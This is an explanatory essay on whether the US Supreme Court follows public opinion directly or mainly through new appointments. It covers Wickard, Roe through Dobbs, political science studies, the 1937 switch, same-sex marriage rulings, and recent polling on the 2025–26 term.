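The wheat case, *Wickard v. Filburn*, shows how far the doctrine had moved. A 1938 law allowed Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, to grow about 11 acres of wheat. He sowed 23, intending to use much of the crop on his own farm, and the government fined him for the excess. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and Filburn argued that wheat he fed to his own animals was not commerce. Jackson answered that a farmer who grows his own feed doesn't buy any, and that when many farmers do this, they together affect the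 national price, even though each one hardly matters. Congress could therefore regulate a local activity if all activity of that kind, added up, substantially affected interstate commerce.

Eight justices decided the case because James Byrnes, another Roosevelt appointee, had just resigned. Roberts and Stone, the only two whom Roosevelt had not originally appointed, agreed with the rest, so turnover had mainly removed the people who would have objected.

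Public support for this much federal power is harder to judge. Roosevelt's coalition had won three presidential elections in a row, and in a 1941 referendum 81% of the wheat growers who voted approved the quotas. But six days before the ruling, Republicans won more votes than Democrats in the House elections. Voters had repeatedly backed federal management of the economy in general, but that doesn't show they supported fining a farmer for growing wheat to feed his chickens.

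The same justices also ruled against the wishes of part of the coalition. In *Smith v. Allwright* (1944) they held that Texas Democrats could not exclude Black voters from primaries, nine years after the Court had unanimously allowed it. Roberts, the lone dissenter, complained that such reversals made the Court's rulings like a railway ticket "good for this day and train only". Frankfurter, who had voted with the majority, wrote privately that nothing relevant had changed except the Court's membership. Thurgood Marshall, the winning lawyer in *Smith*, made the same complaint when he dissented as a justice in 1991, and warned that *Roe v. Wade* might be overruled next.

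### Roe, Casey and Dobbs

The Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe* in 1973, when Gallup polls showed the public almost evenly divided about legal abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. Republican presidents had appointed five of the seven justices in the majority. The parties had not yet taken opposite sides on abortion, but by the 1980s reversing *Roe* was one of the Republicans' main stated aims.

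The table shows each of the nine seats across the three decisions. "For" means a vote for a constitutional right to abortion, and the letter marks the party of the president who first appointed the justice.

| *Roe*, 1973 | *Casey*, 1992 | *Dobbs*, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Burger (R), for | Rehnquist (R), against | Roberts (R), left open |
| Rehnquist (R), against | Scalia (R), against | Gorsuch (R), against |
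| Douglas (D), for | Stevens (R), for | Kagan (D), for |
| Brennan (R), for | Souter (R), for | Sotomayor (D), for |
| Stewart (R), for | O'Connor (R), for | Alito (R), against |
| White (D), against | White (D), against | Barrett (R), against |
| Marshall (D), for | Thomas (R), against | Thomas (R), against |
| Blackmun (R), for | Blackmun (R), for | Breyer (D), for |
| Powell (R), for | Kennedy (R), for | Kavanaugh (R), against |

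Between 1973 and 1992, six of the seven justices who had supported *Roe* left, and Republican presidents filled every vacancy. Those appointments could have easily produced a majority to overturn *Roe*, but four of the six new justices voted to keep the core of the right, so support fell only from seven votes to five.

Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter wrote the controlling opinion in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. They refused to overturn *Roe* merely because of "a present doctrinal disposition to come out differently from the Court of 1973", but they did narrow it. States still could not ban abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb, but they could regulate it earlier in pregnancy if they did not place an "undue burden" on the woman's choice. The Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour waiting period and struck down a rule requiring a wife to notify her husband.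 Gallup polls that year found most people in favour of legal abortion in at least some circumstances, and more than 70% in favour of each restriction. The compromise was therefore fairly close to public opinion, except on notifying husbands.

Ginsburg's arrival in 1993 raised the number of justices who supported the right to abortion to six, where it stayed until Alito replaced O'Connor in 2006. In 2000 the Court struck down a state ban on one abortion procedure, five to four. In 2007, with Alito in O'Connor's seat, it upheld a similar federal ban by the same margin, without overruling *Roe* or *Casey*.

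Precedent protected the right to abortion again in June 2020. Roberts had dissented in 2016 when the Court struck down Texas restrictions on abortion clinics. After Brett Kavanaugh replaced Kennedy, the Court considered a nearly identical Louisiana law, and Roberts cast the fifth vote to strike it down. He still thought the 2016 decision was wrong, but said that the Court should treat like cases alike. Because the same justice considered almost the same law twice, the effect of precedent is unusually clear here.

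Mississippi had just asked the Court to hear a case about its ban on abortions after fifteen weeks. At first it wanted the justices to relax the rule about bans early in pregnancy, not to abolish the right to abortion. Ginsburg died that September, and Barrett was on the Court by the end of October. When Mississippi filed its main brief the following summer, it argued that the Constitution protected no right to abortion. Kiel points out that the appointment had changed the arguments as well as the votes.

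In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, six justices voted to uphold Mississippi's fifteen-week abortion ban, but only five voted to overrule *Roe* and *Casey*. Roberts would have upheld the ban and gone no further. Two years earlier, his position would probably have controlled the outcome, but with Barrett on the Court, the other five conservatives could overrule both cases without him. On the voting scores that Kiel uses, Barrett's arrival hardly moved the median. Roberts and Kavanaugh scored 0.43 and 0.45 in the 2022 term, when the justices ranged from about −4 to 2.6. These scores average over many kinds of case, so they can obscure a disagreement about whether to keep one precedent.

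Republicans had waited more than forty years since Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, about four times as long as the simple model of vacancies predicts for winning over a 6–3 court. Most of the extra delay came from Republican appointees who would not vote to overrule. Once presidents screened nominees more carefully, three appointments in four years were enough when combined with the votes of Thomas and Alito, whom earlier Republican presidents had appointed.

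By then, the doctrine the coalition wanted was further from the public's view than the one it would replace. National surveys in 2022 found that about six in ten adults wanted abortion legal in all or most cases, and 57% disapproved of *Dobbs* soon after the decision. Opinion on a fifteen-week ban was much more evenly divided, and a Wall Street Journal poll that spring found slightly more people in favor than opposed. So the narrower ruling Roberts favored might have suited the public better than either *Casey* or the majority opinion.

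*Dobbs* let elected politicians decide whether to ban abortion. In August 2022 Kansas voters rejected, by 59% to 41%, an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from their state constitution. Two years later Kansas voted to return Donald Trump to office, as did the country. He had appointed three of the five justices who signed the majority opinion in *Dobbs*.

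## Whether sitting judges respond to public opinion without being replaced

Replacement accounts for nearly all of the change between *Roe* and *Dobbs*, but abortion may be unusual, because one party made it a test for nominees. If sitting justices respond directly to public opinion, a court could stay close to the public through a long stretch without vacancies. Political scientists have argued for over thirty years about whether they do. The answer affects how much of a court's movement can be credited to appointments, since any movement that doesn't come from sitting justices has to come from new ones.

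### Measuring the public and the Court

Most of this research compares the share of the Court's decisions that are liberal with how liberal the public is on policy, and tracks both over time. A public database codes each decision by who won, so a ruling for a criminal defendant or a union usually counts as liberal, and a ruling for the police or an employer as conservative. The measure of public opinion is the "public mood", an index that the political scientist James Stimson built from answers to hundreds of survey questions, repeated over many years, on subjects such as crime, race and welfare spending.

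Both are rough measures. The liberal share, like the voting scores used to measure justices' drift, depends on which cases the Court hears. If the Court rules that police need a warrant to search a phone, defendants may bring harder cases, such as those over phone searches at the border, and lose some of them. The liberal share then falls although no justice has become more conservative. The mood index is very general. Support for same-sex marriage rose for two decades while the general mood moved up and down, so a justice could follow public opinion on marriage closely without the comparison showing it.

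The Court's decisions also vary much more than the public mood. In the data Johnson and Strother used, covering 1952 to 2018, the mood stayed between 53% and 72% liberal, while the liberal share of decisions ranged from 35% to 80%. Unless justices amplify every change in the public mood, much of the variation in their decisions has another cause.

Even a close match between public mood and the Court's decisions wouldn't prove that the public had influenced the Court. If the murder rate doubled in ten years, voters might ask for longer sentences, and judges, who read the same news, might lose sympathy for defendants. Public mood and the Court's decisions would then turn conservative together, even if the judges ignored what voters wanted. The influence could also run the other way, if people come to accept what the justices decide or react against it. Slow trends also often match by chance.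 If the mood makes only two or three big swings in fifty years, fifty yearly readings contain much less information than fifty independent readings would.

Enns and Wohlfarth point out in *Making Sense of the Supreme Court-Public Opinion Relationship* that nearly 90% of the variation in the public's mood reflects differences between periods of unchanged Court membership, rather than changes within them. The public's mood and the Court's membership have therefore tended to change together, which makes it very hard to say which of them moved the Court's decisions.

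The same problem arises with a 1974 school desegregation case, in which the Court refused, five to four, to make Detroit's suburbs take part in integrating the city's schools. Thurgood Marshall complained in dissent that the ruling reflected a perceived public mood that integration had gone far enough. Enns and Wohlfarth use his remark to illustrate how justices stay within limits the public will accept. But Richard Nixon had appointed four of the five justices in the majority, so replacement explains the ruling at least as well.

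### A five-year lag

Mishler and Sheehan (1993), in *The supreme court as a countermajoritarian institution?*, began the modern dispute. They compared the public's mood with the Court's liberalism from 1956 to 1989, removing from each series whatever its own past could predict so that two slow trends wouldn't match just because both were slow. The remaining variation in mood still predicted the remaining variation in the Court's liberalism about five years later. They concluded that the public influenced the Court both through appointments and directly, with some justices adjusting slightly, perhaps without realising it.

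A five-year delay is long for a judge responding directly to public opinion but about right for appointments, because at the vacancy rates described earlier a president could expect to fill between one and three seats in that time. Norpoth and Segal (1994), in *Popular Influence on Supreme Court Decisions*, argued that a direct response should appear without such a delay. They reanalysed the data and found no sign of one. They did find an abrupt and permanent shift in the Court's decisions, which they attributed to new appointments.

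If sitting judges follow public opinion, their decisions should drift with it and drift back when it reverses, whereas new judges should cause an abrupt, lasting change in the Court's decisions. Nixon's four appointees, who joined between 1969 and 1972, could have caused such a change. Mishler and Sheehan published a reply alongside the critique, with further analysis, and still argued that public opinion directly influences the Court.

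Yet Mishler and Sheehan's own results had already suggested that the link was weak. They reported that it vanished or turned negative after 1981, which they blamed on an unbroken run of conservative and moderate appointments. If they were right, the public's influence on sitting justices was too small to offset the effect of the new ones.

### Separating opinion from events

In *The Least Dangerous Branch Revisited* (2004), McGuire and Stimson counted only cases in which the Court reversed the lower court, because they thought affirmances were a poor guide to which way the justices wanted to move the law. Among reversals, they found that public mood was a powerful influence even after they allowed for the justices' ideology.

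Giles, Blackstone and Vining (2008), in *The Supreme Court in American Democracy*, instead counted each justice's votes from 1956 to 1999. They found only a small effect, on as few as a fifth of the justices. To explain it, they reasoned that justices who follow the public to protect the Court should do so promptly and in the cases people notice. They found no such pattern, so they concluded that some justices' own views had probably changed along with everyone else's.

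Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Does Public Opinion Influence the Supreme Court?*, examined 5,675 individual decisions from 1958 to 2008. Unlike studies of yearly averages, this let them account for facts about each case, such as whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal or a conservative direction, which matters because the Court usually reverses (the side asking for review won 64% of argued cases). They found that a liberal decision was significantly more likely when the public mood was liberal, but admitted that they couldn't say why, since the justices are members of the public too. Stimson's index of that mood has four readings a year, so the thousands of cases share about 200 readings, most of them very close to the one before, and the large number of cases helps less than it seems to.

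Casillas, Enns and Wohlfarth (2011), in *How Public Opinion Constrains the U.S. Supreme Court*, made the most determined attempt to separate public opinion from the events that shape it. They collected six measures of national conditions: unemployment, inflation, income inequality, the murder rate, the military's share of the federal budget and the direction of major new laws. These measures explained 76% of the variation in public mood. They then used the same measures to estimate how far events had moved the median justice, and added that estimate to their model alongside public mood. If public mood mattered only because it reflected these events, its effect should have disappeared.

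Among the reversals studied, from 1956 to 2000, a one-point liberal shift in public mood raised the liberal share by about 1.6 points at first and by about 1.05 points in the long run. The long-run estimate has a wide margin of error, from almost nothing to about two points. The test also accounts only for the events on its list, which leaves out, for example, changing attitudes to race and to women's work that might influence both judges and voters.

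The same model gives a rough estimate of the effect of replacing justices. A typical change in public mood (one standard deviation) moved the liberal share of reversals by a little over 4 percentage points. A typical change in the median justice's ideology, as judged by newspaper editorials written before confirmation, moved it by nearly 12. That ideology score can change only when the Court's membership does, so by this estimate appointments mattered almost three times as much as the public's current mood.

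### After the Warren Court

At least a dozen studies appeared in leading journals between 1993 and the publication of Johnson and Strother's *The Supreme Court's (Surprising?) Indifference to Public Opinion* (2021), and all but one reported a meaningful link between public opinion and the Court's decisions. The findings differed on which cases showed the link. Casillas and colleagues found an effect in cases that did not make the front page of the *New York Times*, but could not confirm one in cases that did. Other researchers found the link only in prominent cases, and one pair found it in very prominent and very obscure cases but not in those between. Johnson and Strother suspected that the statistical models were producing these results, so they returned to a simple comparison of public mood and liberal decisions in each term.

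| Period | Relationship between mood and liberal decisions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All terms, 1952–2018 | Positive | 0.001 |
| Earl Warren as chief justice | Positive | 0.073 |
| Warren Burger | Flat | 0.516 |
| William Rehnquist | Weakly positive | 0.041 |
| John Roberts, to 2018 | Negative | 0.034 |
| All terms after Warren | Flat | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. Over the whole period, a one-point rise in public mood went with a one-point rise in liberal decisions, as earlier researchers had found. But that relationship depends on the Warren years, when the Court and the public were both very liberal, and it disappears in the half-century that followed. Johnson and Strother found no relationship after Warren even when they allowed for the justices' ideology, a year's delay or the prominence of the case.

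This is good evidence against a steady direct response, though Johnson and Strother do not claim to have proved that justices never care what the public thinks. Each chief justice's period has fewer than twenty terms, so a small effect would be easy to miss. A real response could also be hard to see because the public tends to react against government policy, becoming more liberal as policy turns conservative. A conservative president may then be appointing conservative justices just as the public moves left, and sitting justices would have to move left to keep the Court where it was. Controlling for the justices' ideology should correct for this, but researchers have no measure of what justices believe that is fully independent of how they vote.

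The flat relationship between mood and decisions is also a problem for Dahl's theory, because a simple comparison of the two would pick up the effect of appointments as well. The theory could still be right, since a coalition may need about a decade of appointments to gain a majority on a divided court, and by then the mood that elected it may have reversed.

Enns and Wohlfarth, who believe in the direct link, accept that it may have weakened as politics became more polarised. There has been little new testing since 2021, though Dodson cites two studies from 2023 that give some support to the view that the Court is responsive. Badas and Justus, in *Media Attention and Deliberation on the Supreme Court*, found evidence that it responds to negative media attention. Artabe and Badas, in *Measuring the Countermajoritarian Nature of Supreme Court Decisions*, found that it rarely rules against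 majority opinion. The second finding could result from either direct response or appointments, since well-chosen appointees could agree with the public without responding to it.

### Why a justice might follow the public

A justice may follow public opinion out of fear that officials will ignore a ruling or punish the Court for it. In 1831 the justices saw this danger and avoided deciding, on jurisdictional grounds, whether Georgia could regulate Cherokee territory. In 1832 they ruled that it could not. President Andrew Jackson refused to enforce the decision, Georgia seized the land, and the Cherokee were forced west. The two cases suggest that fear can delay an unpopular decision without preventing it.

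There is some modern evidence for this fear. Tom Clark found in 2009 that the Court strikes down fewer federal laws as its public support declines. He treats bills in Congress to curb the Court as a warning of that decline, even though few such bills pass. Matthew Hall found in 2014 that the public mood affected decisions only in prominent cases where elected officials, rather than lower courts, would have to carry out the ruling. One would expect this pattern if justices worried about defiance. But Spriggs and Hansford found no such caution in the Court's decisions to overrule precedents.

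Justices may also care about the Court's reputation even when nobody threatens to disobey. Casillas and colleagues compared public confidence in the Court with confidence in Congress between 1973 and 2000. When the Court's less prominent decisions departed from the public mood, confidence in it tended to fall afterwards. Few people read such decisions, but journalists and interest groups sometimes draw attention to them later. The pattern did not hold in the last few years of the data, when confidence fell although the Court and the public were fairly close in their views.

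A justice can also protect the Court's reputation without changing a vote. According to Enns and Wohlfarth, a 2016 study found that justices write clearer opinions when they rule against public opinion, presumably because they expect that they will have to defend the result. If justices mainly want the respect of an elite, as Baum and Devins argue, concern for reputation may not move them towards public opinion at all.

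The remaining explanation is that judges and the public respond to the same social changes. During the Vietnam War, federal judges gave draft offenders lighter sentences as the public turned against the war. Beverly Cook concluded in 1977 that judges were following public opinion. Herbert Kritzer replied two years later that sentences had not moved in step with the polls, and that judges may have developed their own doubts about the war. Under either explanation, the change in sentences did not depend on a new president replacing the judges.

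Some legal rules require judges to consider changes in society. Under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, the Court asks whether a national consensus has formed against a penalty, and looks for it in state laws and jury decisions. In 1989 it allowed the execution of people who had committed murder at 16 or 17, by five votes to four, with Anthony Kennedy in the majority. In 2005 it forbade this, also five to four, and Kennedy wrote the opinion. In between, several states had abandoned the practice and the public had become less punitive. New appointments had added one vote against such executions and removed another, so Kennedy's change of side decided the case. This is one of the clearest examples in the Court's history of a direct response to social change.

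### Friedman's bargain and Pildes's reply

*The Will of the People* (2009), by the law professor Barry Friedman, makes the best-known historical case that the Supreme Court responds to public opinion. In the nineteenth century, politicians defied the Court's rulings, changed the number of justices and removed cases from its jurisdiction. Friedman argues that Americans gradually came to accept judicial supremacy, but on the tacit condition that the justices did not stray too far from what most people thought the Constitution should mean. He says the Court and the public come to agree on contentious issues over time, because justices know the Court needs public support to be effective.

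This theory doesn't require the public to follow the Court closely. Enns and Wohlfarth describe a range of outcomes that people will tolerate, and on this view justices only have to avoid the extremes. Few Americans in 1965 could have set out a detailed policy on contraception, but most would probably have objected to a total ban. That year, the Court struck down a state law that forbade married couples to use contraceptives.

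Richard Pildes, another law professor, replied in *Is the Supreme Court a "Majoritarian" Institution?* (2010) that scholars had exaggerated how tightly public opinion constrains the Court. His main example was *Citizens United*, decided that January, in which the Court struck down limits on corporate election spending even though a large majority of the public supported them. If the justices can do that on a prominent national issue, the public must tolerate a wide range of outcomes. The wider that range is, the less the theory predicts, because almost any ruling that didn't provoke open revolt would fit it.

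Friedman can answer that his claim is about decades, not single cases. But most of the justices are replaced over decades, so a long-run match between the Court's decisions and public opinion is weak evidence that sitting justices responded to the public. Episodes in which the Court changed direction before its membership changed are better evidence.

### Owen Roberts in 1936 and 1937

In June 1936 the Supreme Court struck down New York's minimum wage law for women by five votes to four, with Owen Roberts in the majority. The following March the same nine justices upheld a similar law from Washington State, again five to four, because Roberts had changed sides. Between the two decisions, President Franklin Roosevelt had proposed adding up to six justices to the Court, and people soon joked that Roberts's vote was the "switch in time that saved nine."

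The dates do not support the simplest version of that story.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1936 | The Court strikes down New York's minimum wage |
| October 1936 | The Court agrees to hear the Washington case |
| November 1936 | Roosevelt wins re-election with over 60% of the vote |
| December 1936 | Roberts votes privately to uphold the Washington law |
| February 1937 | Roosevelt announces his plan to add justices |
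| March 1937 | The Court announces its minimum wage decision |
| April 1937 | The Court upholds the federal law protecting union organising |

Roberts cast his vote about seven weeks before Roosevelt announced the plan, so the plan can't explain it. The election might explain it, and so might the reaction to the June decision, which was very unpopular. Even the Republican platform that month supported state minimum wages for women.

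Roberts gave a legal explanation in a memorandum that became public after his death. He wrote that New York's lawyers had asked the Court only to distinguish a 1923 precedent against minimum wages, not to overrule it, and that he could see no real distinction. This is possible, since he did not always oppose regulation. In 1934 he had written an opinion allowing New York to fix the price of milk. But in June 1936 he joined an opinion that defended the 1923 precedent on its merits, when he could have written separately to say that he was leaving the question open.

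The union decision in April is harder to explain by legal arguments alone. In May 1936 Roberts and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes both thought that Congress could not regulate labor relations in coal mines. Less than a year later both allowed it to regulate them in steel mills. The Court heard the steel case days after Roosevelt announced his plan, so fear of court-curbing could have influenced the two justices. A wave of factory strikes that winter could have too, because the strikes had made it hard to argue that labor disputes in manufacturing were purely local. Roberts later came close to Friedman's view, writing in *The Court and the Constitution* (1951) that it was difficult to see how the Court could have resisted the popular demand for uniform national standards.

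The plan to add justices failed that summer, although Democrats held over three quarters of the Senate. By then the Court had stopped striking down the laws that Roosevelt cared about, and one of the conservative justices had announced his retirement, so Congress had much less reason to act. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that the Court had little to fear. On almost any reading, direct response did happen in 1937, and it took months rather than years. But it followed a depression and an electoral landslide, and we can learn little about such conditions from a yearly index of ordinary public moods. Roosevelt's later appointments then secured the change.

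### Same-sex marriage and the justice in the middle

The Court's rulings on gay rights followed the polls closely, which can look like a direct response to public opinion. In 1985, 44% of Americans thought gay sex should be legal, and the next year the Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. By 2003 the figure was 60%, and the Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas*. In 2013, when a Gallup poll found 53% in favor of same-sex marriage, the Court struck down a federal law that denied recognition to such marriages. In 2015, with support above 60%, it required every state to allow them in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Dodson describes this as a Court moving in step with the public.

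But replacement explains the first big change. Only three justices took part in both *Bowers* and *Lawrence*, and none of them changed their mind about *Bowers*. John Paul Stevens had dissented from it, William Rehnquist still supported it, and Sandra Day O'Connor declined to overrule it, voting against the Texas law because it applied only to same-sex couples. The four dissenting votes of 1986 became a majority of five because Kennedy and Ruth Bader Ginsburg had replaced two justices who upheld the Georgia law, while Clarence Thomas had replaced one of the dissenters.

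Kennedy's seat mattered most. His predecessor, Lewis Powell, had cast a crucial fifth vote in *Bowers*, reportedly telling colleagues that he had never met a homosexual, although one of his clerks was gay. In 1990, after retiring, Powell said he had probably made a mistake. Kennedy wrote the opinions in *Lawrence*, the 2013 case and *Obergefell*. The Republican coalition that appointed him did not want any of these results, and by 2004 its platform called for a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage.

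Kennedy's own views also seem to have moved. As an appeals court judge in 1980, he upheld the Navy's discharge of gay sailors, though courts generally defer to the military. In *Lawrence*, he was careful to say that the case did not involve formal recognition of same-sex relationships, but twelve years later he wrote the opinion in *Obergefell* requiring it. There he described the public's growing tolerance and argued that each generation can see injustices that earlier ones missed, but he also insisted that basic rights do not depend on elections. Shared social change fits this record better than fear, since the Court faced no serious threat in 2015.

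Concern for the Court's standing may still have affected the timing. In 2013 the justices disposed of a case about California's ban on same-sex marriage without deciding whether such bans were constitutional. In October 2014 they declined to hear appeals from five states whose bans lower courts had struck down. Same-sex couples began marrying in those states, and the justices could see the reaction before they ruled for the whole country.

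*Obergefell* was still a five-to-four decision. The four Democratic appointees voted for the right to marry, and the four Republican appointees other than Kennedy voted against it, even though all nine had lived through the same change in public opinion. Enns and Wohlfarth found in an earlier study that the swing justice's votes follow the public mood in closely divided cases, which may be enough to make a court responsive when one justice sits between two blocs. Kennedy retired in 2018, and on today's Court a change in public opinion would have to move two of the six Republican appointees to produce the same kind of majority.

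## How close the Supreme Court is to the public today

The public mood index is too general to show whether people like the Court's decisions. A more direct method is to ask people how they would decide the cases before the Court and compare their answers with the rulings. One team of political scientists has done this regularly since 2020, so the record is short. The results also depend a good deal on which cases pollsters ask about and how they describe them.

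### The same exam for justices and the public

*A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022) draws on surveys of between 1,500 and about 2,200 American adults from April 2010, April 2020 and April 2021. Respondents gave their views on 32 prominent cases from those years' Supreme Court terms, ten to twelve in each survey. The questions were about policy rather than legal reasoning. In 2020, for example, 83% said it should be illegal to fire someone for being gay, and that June the Court held that it was.

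Scores that come only from justices' votes can't be compared with opinion polls, just as marks from two different exams can't be compared unless the exams are equally hard. Here the justices and the public answer some of the same questions. A statistical model then places everyone on one line from liberal to conservative, by treating the probability that person *i* takes the Court's side in case *j* as

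Φ(βⱼxᵢ − αⱼ).

xᵢ is the person's position on the line, and βⱼ is how strongly, and in which direction, the case divides people by ideology. A higher αⱼ means fewer people of any ideology support the Court's side. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Suppose the Court issues a conservative ruling in a case where β is 1 and α is 0. Someone at 0 has an even chance of agreeing with it, someone at 1 has an 84% chance, and someone at −1 has a 16% chance. The model estimates the positions that best fit people's answers and the justices' votes. Nobody has to label a ruling conservative beforehand, because the model estimates its direction from who supports it.

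In the model, the Court is an extra voter who always sides with the majority. The average respondent is at 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of public opinion.

In 2010, with Anthony Kennedy as the median justice, the Court was almost exactly at 0. By 2020 the more conservative John Roberts had become the median, but the Court was still very close to 0, partly because he joined the liberals in several big cases. By the 2021 survey, Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and the Court was at 0.73, about where the average Republican was and to the right of roughly three quarters of Americans.

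A single appointment seems to have caused most of this shift, as the replacement channel would predict. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The median justice's voting score hardly changed when Barrett arrived, though such scores have no fixed link to public opinion and could miss a real move away from the public. Each survey also covers a new set of cases, and the public can be compared with the justices only through the ten to twelve cases that respondents were asked about. Jessee and colleagues found that dropping any one case made little difference, but the major disputes of a whole term could still have happened to make the Court look conservative.

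### From a perfect match to six in fourteen

The same three researchers run an annual survey called SCOTUSPoll. In *What Do The American People Think About the 2023 Supreme Court Cases?*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2023) describe a typical round, in which the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,029 adults online in early April, before the Court had decided most of the term's major cases.

Summarising the results in an interview for Wake Up To Politics' *The Supreme Court Is The Median Voter*, Neil Malhotra said the Court ruled to the right of the public in several important cases in the terms that began in 2021 and 2022, which included *Dobbs*. The public still supported some of its rulings. In YouGov (2023), 69% of respondents opposed the use of race in admissions to private colleges, a practice the Court restricted that June.

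Malhotra said that after *Dobbs* the Court agreed with the public more consistently. There were exceptions, such as the 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution. YouGov's *Reflections on the Supreme Court's 2024 rulings* (2024) found 20% in favor of immunity and 63% against, though the question covered any action a president takes, which is broader than the immunity the Court granted.

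In the 2024–25 term the Court agreed with most respondents in every major case that SCOTUSPoll covered, including some with conservative results and some with liberal ones. The Court let states ban certain treatments for transgender minors, as 64% of respondents wanted, and let the government regulate kits for making guns at home, as 75% wanted. Respondents were most closely divided over allowing publicly funded charter schools to be religious, which they opposed by 51% to 49%. The justices split four to four in that case, which left in place a ruling against the school.

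The perfect record depended on that last case, and *SCOTUS Survey* (2025) shows that the majority view there changed with the order of the arguments. Half the respondents read the argument against religious charter schools first, and 53% of them opposed the schools. The other half read the argument in favor first, and 52% of them supported the schools. If the survey had used only the second order, the Court's result would have been at odds with public opinion.

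A year later, the Court was much further from public opinion. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Major Supreme Court decisions this term are underwater with Americans* (2026), a majority of SCOTUSPoll's respondents agreed with the Court in only six of 14 major cases in the 2025–26 term, and average agreement was 48%. Two rulings against President Trump, on tariffs and birthright citizenship, were among the most popular, while rulings on campaign finance and guns were among the least popular.

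The same nine justices sat in both terms, so replacement can't explain the drop, and they probably didn't all turn away from public opinion within a year. The cases were different, which is also a reason for caution about the earlier improvement. Malhotra speculated that the justices had moderated after *Dobbs* to repair the Court's reputation, partly by choosing cases in which the public would be on their side. That would be a direct response to public opinion, and it may have happened, but a run of cases that happened to have popular answers would produce the same poll results.

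### The same term in another poll

The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) gives a much more favorable picture of the 2025–26 term. Majorities of the 1,076 adults surveyed in late July favored 11 of the 13 Court decisions they were asked about. Support ranged from 81% for limits on police access to cell phone location data to 47% for letting parties coordinate their spending with candidates.

The two polls had agreed a year earlier. In July 2025 the Marquette Law School Poll found majority support for all seven rulings it covered, and SCOTUSPoll had also found that the Court's decisions matched majority opinion in every case it covered.

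Counting majorities exaggerates the conflict between the two polls. Five of the 13 decisions in the 2026 Marquette poll had between 47% and 53% support, which is within the margin of error of an even split, so the number with majority support could easily have been 8 or 13 instead of 11. More than half of SCOTUSPoll's cases also fell between 40% and 60%. Yet average support was about 60% across the 13 Marquette decisions and 48% in SCOTUSPoll, a gap too large for a few close results to explain.

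The choice of cases may explain some of it. Marquette's list included four defeats for Trump: on tariffs, on birthright citizenship, on his attempt to remove a Federal Reserve board member, and on a $5 million verdict won by the journalist E. Jean Carroll, whose case the Court declined to hear. All four had at least 63% support. But average support for the other nine decisions was 58%, and SCOTUSPoll also covered the tariff and citizenship cases. Case choice could account for the rest only if the decisions in SCOTUSPoll's remaining cases were unusually unpopular.

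The polls also worded their questions differently. SCOTUSPoll presents two opposing views and asks respondents which one they share, without mentioning any ruling. Marquette's pollsters say what the Court held, often name the part of the Constitution involved, and ask respondents whether they favor the decision. Someone who has never thought about the issue may be inclined to trust the Court and favor its ruling.

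On guns, for example, whether the public appears to agree with the Court depends heavily on which question a pollster asks. In the Marquette Law School Poll, 61% favored the ruling against a law that made it a felony for any "unlawful user" of drugs to have a gun, whereas FiftyPlusOne describes both of the gun rulings in SCOTUSPoll as deeply unpopular. In the same month, YouGov (2026) found that 79% thought people addicted to drugs should not be allowed to buy firearms. A person can favor the ruling and still oppose sales to addicts, because the ruling did not stop the government from blocking those sales, and someone who smokes marijuana at weekends may be an unlawful user without being addicted.

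Support for birthright citizenship was just as sensitive to wording. OPB's *As birthright citizenship goes to Supreme Court, here's how Americans feel about it* (2026) collected several polls from before the ruling. In one by YouGov, 51% supported birthright citizenship in general, but only 31% supported it for babies whose parents were "undocumented". The question did not mention that the Constitution protects it. After the ruling, 63% in the Marquette poll favored a decision that covered those same babies. That question cited the 14th Amendment.

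Announcing a decision seems to change public opinion little, at least in well-known cases. According to Opinion Today (2026), a Marquette poll in May, before the Court ruled, found that about two thirds of respondents disagreed with Trump on birthright citizenship and on removing members of the Federal Reserve's board. In the same poll, 63% wanted the Court to uphold state bans on transgender athletes in women's sports. In July, 63% supported the ruling on birthright citizenship, 70% supported the one on the Federal Reserve, and 65% supported the one on transgender athletes.

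Opinion did move on a less familiar question, whether states may count mail-in ballots that arrive after election day. In April the Marquette Law School Poll found the public evenly divided. After the Court allowed the practice, 62% favored the decision. Only 21% had heard a lot about that ruling, compared with 40% for birthright citizenship, so some respondents may have simply adopted the Court's position.

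Both sets of pollsters asked about at least four of the same disputes, though not always at the same time. The table gives the share of respondents on the side the Court eventually took. The ranges cover the results from the two orders in which SCOTUSPoll's respondents saw the options. The 62% figure for the TikTok ruling comes from Marquette Law School Poll's *Public opinion favors Supreme Court decision limiting Trump tariffs* (2026).

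| Dispute | SCOTUSPoll, April 2025 | Marquette, after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks on sexual websites | 79–80% | 75% |
| Ban on TikTok | 57–58% | 62% |
| Birthright citizenship | 58% | 63% |
| Louisiana's second majority-Black district | 69–75% | 53% |

The first three pairs are close, but the fourth, on *Louisiana v. Callais*, differs by at least 16 points, with less support for the Court's position in the Marquette poll. SCOTUSPoll told respondents that the state had gone from one majority-Black district to two, and asked whether "using race in this way" was constitutional. Marquette, 15 months later, described the decision as a reading of the Voting Rights Act and mentioned that Louisiana had acted to protect Black voters' ability to elect candidates of their choice. Many Americans dislike official uses of race but also support civil rights laws, so each wording may have appealed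 to a different belief. The decision had also divided the parties by July 2026, with 75% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats in favor. The two polls can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the intervening 15 months.

Both polls show that most people liked the best-known rulings against Trump and that the campaign finance ruling lacked a majority. Averaging the two counts for 2025–26 and calling the Court moderately popular would be a mistake. Neither count updates the 0.73 from 2021, because neither places the Court and the public on one scale. The closest thing to an update is Malhotra's remark in 2025 that the Court moves between the median voter and the average Republican, and is never more liberal than the public.

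### Liking the rulings and liking the Court

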